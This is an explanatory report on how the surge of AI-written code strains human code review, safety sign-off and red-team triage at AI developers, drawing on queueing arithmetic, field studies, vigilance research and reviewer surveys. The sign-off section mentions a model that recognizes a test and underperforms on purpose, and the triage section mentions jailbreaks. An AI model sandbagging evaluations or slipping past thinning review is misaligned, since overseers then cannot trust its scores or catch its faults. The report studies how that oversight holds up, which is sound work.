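# How the volume of AI-generated work changes human review inside AI developers

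## What do people review inside an AI developer, and how much is there now?

Inside a company that builds AI models, human review is the checking employees do before work takes effect. Engineers read each other's changes to the company's software. Senior staff weigh the evidence on whether a new model is safe enough to use or sell. Security and safety teams sort through reports that someone has found a way to make a model misbehave. Companies set up these routines when people produced nearly all the work, at human speed.

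Three of the largest AI developers, Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and OpenAI (ChatGPT), now hand much of their coding to AI agents, which are models that edit files and run commands on their own for minutes or hours. Agents also run experiments and look for faults. A person must still approve much of their work, and whether that person still catches the faults in it depends partly on which process the work goes through.

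### Code review

Code review starts with a pull request, a set of changes that an engineer, or an agent working for one, proposes for the company's shared code. The request shows the old and new code side by side. Automatic builds and tests, known as continuous integration (CI), run on the changes and block them if they fail. A reviewer, traditionally a colleague who knows that part of the code, then reads the changes, asks for any corrections and approves the request. The changes can then be merged into the shared code, and from there they reach users. If a fault turns up later, an engineer can revert the changes, which means undoing them with a new change.

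A reviewer decides only whether a change may go in, and can block it by withholding approval. Changes no longer all get the same review. According to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), the team that builds Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, first runs layers of automated checks, then uses a classifier to determine whether a change needs zero, one or two human approvers. Wang also gives code review two purposes, finding faults before they ship and spreading knowledge of the code around the team. A reviewer who approves without reading does neither, but counting reverts can reveal only the failure to find faults.

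### Sign-off on safety

Sign-off is the recorded decision by named people that a model is safe enough for its next use, which may be a public launch or something less visible, such as letting the whole staff work with the model. They base the decision on many evaluation results, such as scores from tests of whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a network, and whether its safeguards hold up under attack.

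Large developers decide in advance which risks they will test for. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the company's framework as a set of protocols for severe risks in four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information; cybersecurity; machine-learning research; and harmful manipulation. Google adds an exploratory approach to misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

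Staff then turn the results into a written judgement. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, runs to more than ninety pages. Its cybersecurity chapter begins with threat models, which set out who might do what harm and how. It then assesses the model against a "critical capability level", Google's term for a threshold above which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards. It goes on to cover elicitation (getting a model to show its full ability), testing by outsiders, and conclusions. The chapter on chemical and biological weapons also has a part on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance, which considers whether the model recognized a test and scored low on purpose, something nobody could tell from the scores alone.

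A few senior people decide whether major work goes ahead. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), which describes how the company's researchers work, states that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". These decision-makers seldom run the tests themselves and instead read what others have written about them, so a drafting mistake can go unnoticed and affect the decision.

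### Triage of red-team findings

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave so that its makers can fix the fault. A typical finding is a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards) or a security vulnerability in the software around the model. Employees, hired testers, members of the public and other AI models can report these findings. Monitoring software adds a stream of alerts about what users and internal agents are doing.

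Triage means sorting these findings and alerts by validity and severity to decide which ones people act on first. Someone tries to reproduce each reported weakness, discards duplicates and mistakes, and rates the severity of what remains. Google's Gemini 4 Argon report, for example, describes how the company evaluates the severity of jailbreaks. Serious findings go to a team that can patch the software, retrain the model or add a filter, and then someone tests whether the fix works.

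A serious finding can delay a launch if the person doing triage passes it to the people who sign off. But triage mostly decides the order of work, and a finding rated low may never be addressed, so triage errors are harder to notice than code review errors. A bad merge tends to break something, and engineers can trace the damage back to it. If a tired analyst closes a real weakness as a duplicate, the mistake goes unnoticed until an attacker finds the weakness.

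### What would count as erosion

Review erodes when every change still gets an approval and every launch a signed document, but the checking behind them becomes less thorough. Four properties of review can decline in this way, and people can measure each at least roughly.

Coverage is the share of changes, findings or decisions that a person looks at. It is the easiest measure of review to collect, but also the easiest to keep high without careful review, because a click is recorded as a look even if the person didn't read the item.

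Depth is how closely the reviewer examines the item. Researchers estimate it from written comments, the time a reviewer spends, or the share of human approvals that have no written comment, called silent approvals. All three measures are imperfect. For example, reviewers also leave fewer comments when the code improves, so a drop in comments doesn't necessarily mean shallower review.

Independence is how separate a reviewer is from whoever made the work. A colleague is more independent than the author. The independence of a second copy of the model that wrote the code is harder to judge, since it may have the same blind spots. The same concern applies to sign-off if one model helps run the tests, drafts the findings and summarizes them for the people who decide.

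A reviewer has the power to block if work can't go ahead over their objection. The evidence is how often reviewers reject work or send it back, and what happens next. If nobody on a team has refused anything for a year, the engineers may be excellent, or the reviewers may have stopped trying.

Review can lose one property while another appears intact. The Claude Code team's goal, as Wang states it, is for most pull requests to merge with at most one human in the loop, who can be the author. A team could meet that goal with a human looking at every change but nobody except the author looking at any. The goal is public, which matters when deciding whether to call the change "erosion". A company that openly drops human approval for low-risk changes has redesigned its process, and outsiders can debate whether the new one works. If it keeps the old rule while its reviewers skim, outsiders have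 no announced change to evaluate.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's merges show the steepest growth on record. The company averaged around 2,500 merged changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day "as of September", according to its account of rebuilding its source control, the system that stores code and its history (Anthropic, 2026). In the blog post *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) described the company's daily chart, which covers the months in between.

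| Point in 2026 | Changes merged per day, main repository |
|---|---|
| January (weekdays) | about 1,000 |
| Late May | about 3,000 |
| Mid-July (weekdays) | 6,000 to 8,000 |
| End of July, "quiet week" | under 1,000 |
| Mid-August | over 10,000 |
| Early September | about 17,000 |
| September 9 | 30,401 |

On this chart, 30,000 is the peak, while the May figure is an average. Comparing the two gives growth of about twelve times in four months. Using the early-September level instead of the peak gives about seven times.

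The chart also changes its unit. It counts pull requests until late May, then increasingly counts change requests in Antique, Anthropic's new review system, which had almost replaced pull requests by mid-July. If engineers or agents split their work into smaller pieces under the new system, merges would rise faster than the amount of code to read. The count covers only Anthropic's main repository. Claude Code has its own, where merged pull requests "more than doubled" from June to September, according to Wang, a much slower rise than in the main repository. If the quiet week was a company holiday, as the label suggests, most merges this summer still depended on somebody being at work to start or approve them.

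If reviewers spent five minutes reading each change, 2,500 changes would take a little over 200 hours, a full day's work for 26 people. Reading 30,000 changes would take 2,500 hours, a full day's work for more than 300 people.

Anthropic's other two figures count lines of code. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged to production as of May, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The figure counts only lines that the company can attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers its 80% conservative, because its attribution has gaps and because the remaining lines include automatically generated files that no person typed.

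The second figure is the eightfold rise in output per engineer. The opening of *When AI builds itself* compares code shipped per quarter with 2021–2025, while the body compares the typical engineer's daily output in the second quarter of 2026 with 2024. The comparison with 2024 is safer to rely on, because output was flat from 2021 to 2024 but began to climb during 2025. The figure also covers output only through June, before most of the climb in merges.

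Anthropic itself calls eightfold "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines measure quantity and not quality. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, worked out what the number might imply for research. Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output at Anthropic, under every economic model in the analysis. That assumes the new lines are as good and as concise as those from before 2025, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion. (Claude checked the math, Kwa adds, but no second human did.)

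If agents write wordier code than people did, useful work has grown less than eightfold, but reviewers still have to read the extra code. Anthropic wrote in the same piece that human code review had become "a new bottleneck".

### Google and OpenAI

*AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security* (Blake, 2026) covers Google's best-known figure. In April 2026, the company reported that AI generated 75% of its new production code, up from 50% in autumn 2025, and that engineers approved it. (The "fails" in the title comes from a 2025 report on AI-generated code by the security firm Veracode, not from a test of Google's code.) This percentage doesn't measure volume, since it could rise from 50% to 75% while the total amount of new code stayed the same. The statement about approval is more useful because, taken literally, it means that engineers review all of the AI-generated code, though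 it leaves open how thoroughly.

In its October 2026 Gemini 4 Argon report, Google also finds that its AI research shows no significant end-to-end acceleration and that humans remain involved as some components of that research become automated. Involvement is a looser standard than approval, though, because an engineer who tells an agent what to build is involved even if nobody reads the result.

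OpenAI's nearest equivalent measures time. By mid-August 2026, its research teams were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, a figure also reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that an agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time, so the figure does not count code, successful experiments or discoveries. Agents can run overnight and several at once, and a day of running may produce one small change or nothing.

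Two other measures of OpenAI's activity are growing even faster, but they are even less closely tied to what people review. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens (the word fragments that a model writes) in June 2026 as in November 2025. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. Agents use many of those tokens for drafts and commands that no one submits for review. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in a November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which counts agent usage as an input and lines of code changed as an output.

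So nobody can rank the three companies by how much their reviewers face, and there is little outside evidence to help. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* that every metric in OpenAI's study of its coding agent Codex comes from OpenAI. Most of the public information on merges and lines of code is Anthropic's account of its own work, and Anthropic sells the tool whose output it is counting. Willison and Kwa are independent writers, but they work from Anthropic's numbers, so they can check the reasoning but not the data. The only evidence from elsewhere is that GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, received roughly a billion commits (saved code changes) in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, though these figures also reached this report through Anthropic.

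### Sign-off and triage

There is much less data on the other two processes. Willison marked Anthropic's public model releases on the merge chart, and they fall on nine dates between February 5 and September 1, 2026, or one every 26 days on average. This is a crude proxy for how often someone at Anthropic had to sign off on something. Releases did not grow nearly as much as merges, and any strain on sign-off would come from the length of the evidence and tight deadlines.

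Triage queues can grow far faster. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model searched important software for security holes and found more than ten thousand of high or critical severity. Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck in cyber defense had moved from finding holes to patching them. The count doesn't measure Anthropic's internal queue, because the holes were spread across the world's software, but it shows how many findings one model can produce in a few weeks.

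## What happens to a review queue when work arrives faster than people can read it?

The load on each reviewer is the number of changes divided by the number of reviewers. If the number of changes triples while a company increases its reviewers by half, each person has twice as much to read. How long each change then waits depends on how close the team already was to capacity.

### The arithmetic of waiting

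Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple model for this. Changes arrive at random, on average λ of them a day. A team takes them one at a time and can get through μ a day on average, some quickly and some slowly. As long as λ stays below μ, the average change spends W days in the system, counting both the wait and the review:

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

Multiplying W by λ gives the number of changes in the system at a typical moment. For a team that can review ten changes a day, the formula gives these figures:

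| Changes arriving per day | Average time in the system | Changes waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 |
| 10 or more | keeps growing | keeps growing |

The review itself takes a tenth of a day in every row, and the rest of the time is spent waiting. Going from 8 to 9.5 arrivals a day adds 19% more work but makes each change take four times as long to get through. Above ten arrivals a day, the queue keeps growing. A team that receives 12 changes a day falls two further behind each day, so after 20 working days 40 changes are waiting.

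Real teams don't behave quite like this. Agents can submit work in bursts, which lengthens waits, and reviewers speed up when they see a long queue. A large pool of interchangeable reviewers also copes better than a small team at the same load, because whoever is free takes the next change, but most code has only a few people who know it well.

Reading every change at Anthropic's September peak, at five minutes each, would take about 300 people working with no slack. Keeping reviewers at 80% load, as in the table's half-day row, would take about 390.

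### The ways out

When changes arrive faster than a team can review them, it can let them wait longer, read them less closely, skip some, add reviewers, or have machines read them. Waiting helps only if the surge is temporary, since otherwise the team never catches up. The open-source project OpenClaw had more than 2,500 open pull requests in February 2026, according to *The Final Bottleneck* (Ronacher, 2026). Reading less closely lets the team review more changes in the same time, but hurried reviewers miss more faults. Adding reviewers also increases the number of changes the team can review, but new reviewers first have to learn the code.

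Skipping review lowers λ, the number of changes that reach a person. Some companies do this by rule. *A practical guide to risk-based code review* (Buenahora, 2026) describes how the software company Tealium automatically labels any pull request that is over 1,000 lines, touches a file without tests or changes a database schema, so that reviewers know where to look first.

Handing reading to machines can raise λ, the arrival rate, instead of lowering it. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) examines software projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot as an AI reviewer. After adoption, contributors submitted more work, with a surge in the first month. Maintainers, the people responsible for accepting changes, reviewed about 10% more pull requests and about 14% more comments on each. If these two increases multiply, maintainers had about a quarter more comments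 to deal with.

A company could also tell its authors to slow down, but few will want to do that just after paying for coding agents. Ronacher points out that writing code used to take longer than reviewing it, so teams whose members did both never felt a need to write less.

### One company's pull requests over 28 months

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record of what a company does when work arrives faster than people can review it. It studies an unnamed mid-sized software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code without capping their use. The study uses the company's internal records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests,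 from January 2024 to April 2026.

Because developers started using AI at different times, the researchers could use a staggered difference-in-differences design. They measured how each developer's monthly pull requests changed after the developer started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. This gives a causal estimate only if the two groups' output would otherwise have followed the same path. Flat trends before adoption support that assumption but can't prove it. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. By April 2026, the researchers' main estimate was an increase of 46% per developer, though other versions of the calculation gave smaller and less certain effects.

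That design covers only how much developers wrote. For review, He and colleagues report company-wide trends without a comparison group, so something other than volume may have contributed to the changes in review.

Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer about doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share that people approved without commenting stayed at around half. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%.

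These percentages hide what happened to the amount of reviewing. Suppose the company used to handle 100 changes in some period. With 3.1-fold growth it now handles 310:

| Human review of a change | Before, out of 100 | After, out of 310 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 | about 1.7-fold |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 | about 2.9-fold |
| None | 11 | 99 | about ninefold |

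People at this company commented on more changes than before, but the number that nobody read grew far faster. The baselines are approximate because He et al. round several of the shares and measure the 3.1-fold growth against a January to April 2025 baseline, which may not match the baseline for each share. If the original coverage was one percentage point higher or lower than 89%, the ninefold rise in unread changes becomes roughly tenfold or eightfold.

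The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three reviews a month both before and after, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. So reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for close reading, and they met the extra demand with approvals that took less effort. Counting pull requests also understates the demand, because the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

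Delays followed the pattern of a queue near its limit. He and colleagues tracked the time within which 90% of changes went from first saved version to merge. This time climbed during 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours and then fell. For changes that received a human review with comments, it peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. The overall figure improved because fewer changes went through close review. Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

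Someone watching only the average delay would have concluded that the company had fixed its bottleneck.

The evidence on quality is somewhat more reassuring. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly as review moved to machines, and a developer's own revert rate didn't rise after they adopted AI. Developers opened more bug fixes in the week after merging AI-written changes, but they also opened more new features, by about the same margin, so they were probably busier overall rather than repairing those changes.

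He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but claim no more than that. Many defects, outages and maintenance problems never lead to a revert, and reverts can shrink as a share of all changes simply because the total is growing. Someone also has to notice a fault before reverting the code, which is less likely if no person has read it. In their supplementary material, they estimate that at the level of AI use in April 2026, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6-fold, against 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Without the company's issue tracker, they can't tell whether developers were clearing old bugs or repairing new ones.

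The company was also unusually well suited to AI coding, with many new repositories and no spending limits. He and his colleagues treat its productivity gain as an upper bound for the industry.

### Firms where reviewers read more closely

Chen and Stratton (2026), economists at Harvard, reach a different result on review depth in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. Their data come from Jellyfish, whose customers use it to track their engineering teams' work. They use a similar design to He and colleagues, but compare firms that adopted AI tools at different times rather than developers inside one firm.

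The August 2026 version of their paper covers 718 firms. After a firm adopted coding agents, its engineers added 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. Finished work, measured by tasks closed in the project-tracking tool Jira, did not increase significantly, and the estimates ruled out a rise of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

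A November revision covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, a sample that Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), an episode of a German podcast, also describes. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarizes the new estimates:

| After a firm adopts coding agents | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
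| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labor spent on review | +43.4% |
| Labor spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Jira tasks finished (borderline significance) | +13.7% |

Review labor rose about as much as lines of code, so these firms seem to have kept human review effort per line about the same. They did this by moving people from writing code to reviewing it and by letting changes wait. Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. Woodruff had written two days earlier that most teams end up approving AI code without really reading it, but withdrew the claim after seeing these results.

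Woodruff still had reservations, because firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most and the paper has no data on outages. The comment count is also a problem, because some of the extra comments may come from machines. About 79% of the firms have adopted AI review tools, although people still do most of the reviewing and commenting. At the company that He and colleagues studied, bots produced about half of all comments, and the researchers excluded those comments.

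The two studies seem to conflict probably because the companies faced different volumes of work, though the studies also differ in how they measure comments and in what they compare. An average firm in the Jellyfish data had about a third more pull requests to review because of agents, and it could handle them by reassigning people and waiting longer. The company with the doubling target had three times as many, which was more than any plausible reassignment could have covered. Even there, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. So reviewers may comment more on the changes they do examine while a growing share of changes gets no comment.

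Reviewers need to know the code, which limits how far a firm can reassign engineers to review. In the November data, people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews. A firm can move an engineer from writing to reviewing in an afternoon, but the engineer can't learn an unfamiliar system that quickly. For the same reason, most companies don't have the large pool of interchangeable reviewers that would shorten queues.

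An earlier version of the research showed no sign of a review problem. Jellyfish, which said this version covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, reported that coding was faster and pull requests moved through the process more quickly, but the number of features shipped did not rise significantly. The later versions separate AI assistants, which suggest code as a person types, from agents, and the review bottleneck appears with agents.

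Other data also show coding speeding up more than finished work. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026), a review of 67 sources, cites usage records from more than 10,000 developers in which merged pull requests rose 98%, review time rose 91% and overall delivery stayed flat. The records appear to come from Faros AI, another seller of engineering analytics. If "review time" means the time until a review is complete, the simple queue produces those two increases together only for teams that had been busy with reviews about a third of the time beforehand. Teams closer to their limit would have seen far longer delays unless they also found more reviewers or spent less time on each change. The figures alone don't show whether teams did either.

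Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, put a number on how poorly AI work substitutes for human work in getting software released. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. In the standard formula, if AI work (A) and human work (H) start out equally important, output is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

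Doubling AI work (A) while human work (H) stays fixed raises output by about 21%, and no increase in A alone can raise it by more than 26%. These figures assume equal weights for illustration, but output has a ceiling with any weights. Only more human work, or a process that needs less of it, can raise that ceiling.

Companies have a strong reason to loosen review. According to Woodruff, Chen and Stratton's simulation of the next five years shows software output growing 57.8% by 2031 and leveling off if review continues at its current pace, but growing 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding does. Woodruff worries that time to approval falls whether a company speeds up review honestly, with smaller changes and better tests, or simply approves more changes automatically.

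### Where the 30.1% to 36.8% finding comes from

Buenahora's guide, which the developer-tools company Cortex published in August 2026, also cites a result from an unnamed "2026 study". As reviewers saw more AI-written pull requests, their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, their comments on specific lines fell by 22%, and the time in the queue more than tripled.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. The reviews date from January to July 2025 and come from open-source projects with at least 100 stars on GitHub, a rough sign of popularity. A GitHub review can end in approval, a request for changes or just a comment, which helps explain the low approval rates.

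The guide combines figures from two different comparisons. For the approval figures and the increase in median wait from 3.9 hours to 13.5, Yu and colleagues split each reviewer's history into an earlier and a later half. For the 22% fall in comments, they sorted all the reviews into ten groups by how experienced the reviewer was with agent code at the time, and compared the first group with the last. Between those two groups, comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79, while approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%. That rise of 14.5 percentage points is about twice the one in the guide.

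Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation, meaning that reviewers get used to agent code being acceptable and inspect it less. They have some evidence against the obvious alternatives. The median size of agents' pull requests stayed flat, so reviewers didn't have smaller changes to check. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. The people whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

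That last point is weaker than it seems. If agents' code improved during 2025, reviewers would have found fewer faults, so they would have approved more and commented less even if they read just as carefully. All the main agents in the study received updates in those months. Yu and colleagues have no direct measure of code quality and say they can't establish the cause. The increase was also clear only for GitHub's Copilot, which had by far the most reviewers. For the other three agents they analyzed separately, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out no change.

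Among individual reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% didn't change.

### How closely do AI developers resemble these firms?

By April 2026, the company that He and colleagues studied labeled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. Anthropic and Google report similar shares for their own code, although the companies count different things. The company in the study also used some of the same tools as Anthropic and Google.

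Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, said in June 2026 that writing code and tests rarely slows the team down anymore, but verification, code review and security do, according to an article from the technical publisher O'Reilly. She also named continuous integration (CI), which has to run on every extra change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

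Bodkin and colleagues also looked at leading open-source AI projects, the closest outsiders can get to inspecting an AI developer's code. Up to June 2026, output in these projects rose and human review comments per line of code fell. The rate was far lower still for accounts that submit work from automated fleets of agents. The drop could partly reflect cleaner or wordier code. Volunteers and outside contributors do some of the reviewing in open-source projects, and their obligations differ from those of employees whose job includes approving a colleague's work.

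The biggest difference is speed. The company in the He study took about a year to triple its volume. Anthropic's daily merges grew between roughly seven- and twelvefold in four months, though its unit of counting changed during that time. If Anthropic's pool of reviewers had grown 1.5-fold over those months, as the other company's did, the load on each reviewer would have risen about five- to eightfold. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how its pool of reviewers changed, or how many of those merges it meant a person to read. None of the field studies covers growth on that scale, so they can't show whether revert rates would stay flat under it.

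AI developers may also be better prepared than other firms to handle a growing review queue. They build the models that do the reviewing, can use them before anyone else, and have engineers who can redesign the review process around them. Other firms mostly have to buy their tools and fit them into their existing process.

A missed fault can also have different consequences at an AI developer. Most of the firms in these studies sell ordinary software, where an engineer can usually undo a bad change once someone spots it. Some of an AI developer's code prepares training data, runs experiments or trains the next model. Bodkin and colleagues warn that a flaw in a trained model may be impossible to detect, and that removing it means training the model again. Reverting the faulty code wouldn't change a model already trained with it.

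## Do reviewers catch less and understand less as they review more?

As the volume of AI-generated work rises, reviewers may give each change less attention and miss faults they would once have caught. They may also learn less about how the code works, which would make them worse at judging the next change. Most of the evidence on attention comes from laboratories, hospitals and flight simulators rather than from code review. The evidence on understanding is a few experiments on learning and a lot of testimony.

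### Rare faults and reliable machines

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, they also gave up sooner on images where they found nothing.

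Trained experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

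Haste may explain some of the laboratory effect. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect disappeared when volunteers could correct their last answer. Wolfe's group later found that, in harder searches that resembled luggage screening, the effect remained even when people could correct their answers.

Reading code is slower than scanning an image, and a reviewer has to work out what the code does instead of recognizing a shape. The radiologists' results suggest that the effect isn't limited to snap judgments, but the percentages will probably differ in code review. The tendency to stop looking early when people rarely find anything is the part most likely to apply to code reviewers.

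That matters because automated checks make faults rarer in the changes people review afterwards. On the Claude Code team, according to Wang, Claude has reviewed and fixed most changes at least once before anyone asks a human to look. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 changes contain a serious fault, and reviewers miss 16% of them, as Wolfe's volunteers did at that rate. Sixteen faults get through. If an AI reviewer removes 90 of the 100 faults first, only ten faulty changes reach a person, who at 1% prevalence misses 30% of them, so three get through. The code is much safer, but the person now reads 1,000 changes to catch seven faults and is more likely to miss each one.

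Attention also fades over time. In Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), people watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and reported when it occasionally moved two steps at once. They missed about one in six of these double steps during the first half hour and about one in four during the second. This decline probably applies less to code review than to watching a stream of alerts, because code reviewers set their own pace and can take breaks.

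A third problem, complacency, arises when a person supervises a machine that is nearly always right. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers were supposed to notice when the system failed to deal with an engine fault. They caught about a third of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it kept changing. People who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them.

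Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this and later research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention, and can't be overcome by practice alone. An engineer who approves one agent's work while directing several others is in much the same position as the volunteers who also had to fly an aircraft.

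### Size, speed and planted faults

The best-known figures on reading speed come from *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (Cohen, 2006), which reports a study of about 2,500 reviews at Cisco. Reviewers found the most faults per line when a change had no more than 200 to 400 lines. Of the reviews that went faster than 450 lines an hour, 87% found fewer faults per line than average. However, nobody knew how many faults the code contained, and people may reasonably read simple code faster. Cohen's company, SmartBear, sold the review tool that Cisco used.

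*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) used better data, from programmers on a training course who logged every fault in their own work, including those found after review. Programmers who reviewed their code at 200 lines an hour or slower caught more than half of its faults. By 2026, the median pull request in the 28-month company study had 61 changed lines, which would take about 18 minutes to review at 200 lines an hour. A reviewer who spends five minutes on it is reading more than 700 lines an hour.

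Experiments that plant faults give a firmer answer, because the researchers know what there was to find. Fregnan and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, asked 106 people to review a change with two faults in different files, and varied which file came first. The order made no difference for one fault, but the odds of finding the other were 64% lower when its file came last. If half the reviewers found that fault when its file came first, about 26% would find it when its file came last. So in a longer change, reviewers may miss more faults in the files near the end.

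In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano et al., 2025), 29 experts looked for planted faults in programs, some of them starting from a language model's review. Those experts concentrated on the places the review flagged instead of searching elsewhere. They reported more minor faults than experts working alone, but no more serious ones, and they saved no time. The study used models from 2024, so a current model would flag more of the serious faults, but people could also become more inclined to look only where it flags something.

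Neither experiment used pull requests written by a coding agent. A direct test would be to hide known faults in agents' changes, mix those changes into engineers' normal review queues and count how many faults the engineers caught, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. No AI developer appears to have published such a test.

### What reviewers report

In the absence of such a test, the largest body of evidence is what reviewers say about themselves. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. All worked at one large multinational, probably Microsoft, which employs three of the four authors. Roughly 240 to 320 people answered each question about what had changed since AI-assisted coding arrived:

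| Change since AI-assisted coding | More often, or agree | Less often, or disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Changes are too large | 60% | 13% |
| I review less thoroughly than I wanted to | 47% | 19% |
| I feel pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| Code is subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| Authors can't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| Descriptions lack the context I need | 20% | 47% |
| Review drains me mentally | 56% | 24% |
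| Review feels less like mentoring | 62% | 19% |
| Review is less useful for understanding the codebase | 43% | 38% |

The differences are statistically significant in every row except the last. About a third of respondents said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. One interviewee, who had been asked to stay in full control of the code, described a sudden change: "I no longer had patience to sit and read line by line".

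These findings are all self-reported, and only 9% of the people invited responded. Tired reviewers may have been more likely to respond than others, or less likely because they were too busy. Newman and colleagues didn't measure how many faults reviewers caught, but 78% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviewing, and only 4% said it had made it worse. People who use AI to review may well catch more faults than they used to while reading less themselves. But 46% also worried, at least half the time, that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Respondents who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who hadn't, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to it.

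Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports a similar complaint from customers, who said their developers were overstretched and gave many pull requests "skims rather than deep reads". Anthropic was announcing a product to solve that problem, and did not report how many pull requests were skimmed.

Interviewees said that descriptions of changes have improved, but that authors are less able to justify what they submit. Both make sense if agents now write the descriptions. A clear description used to be decent evidence that the author understood the change, and reviewers could check work less closely when it came from a colleague with a good record. One interviewee now reviews every pull request as closely as an intern's, because the author's name no longer shows how much thought went into it.

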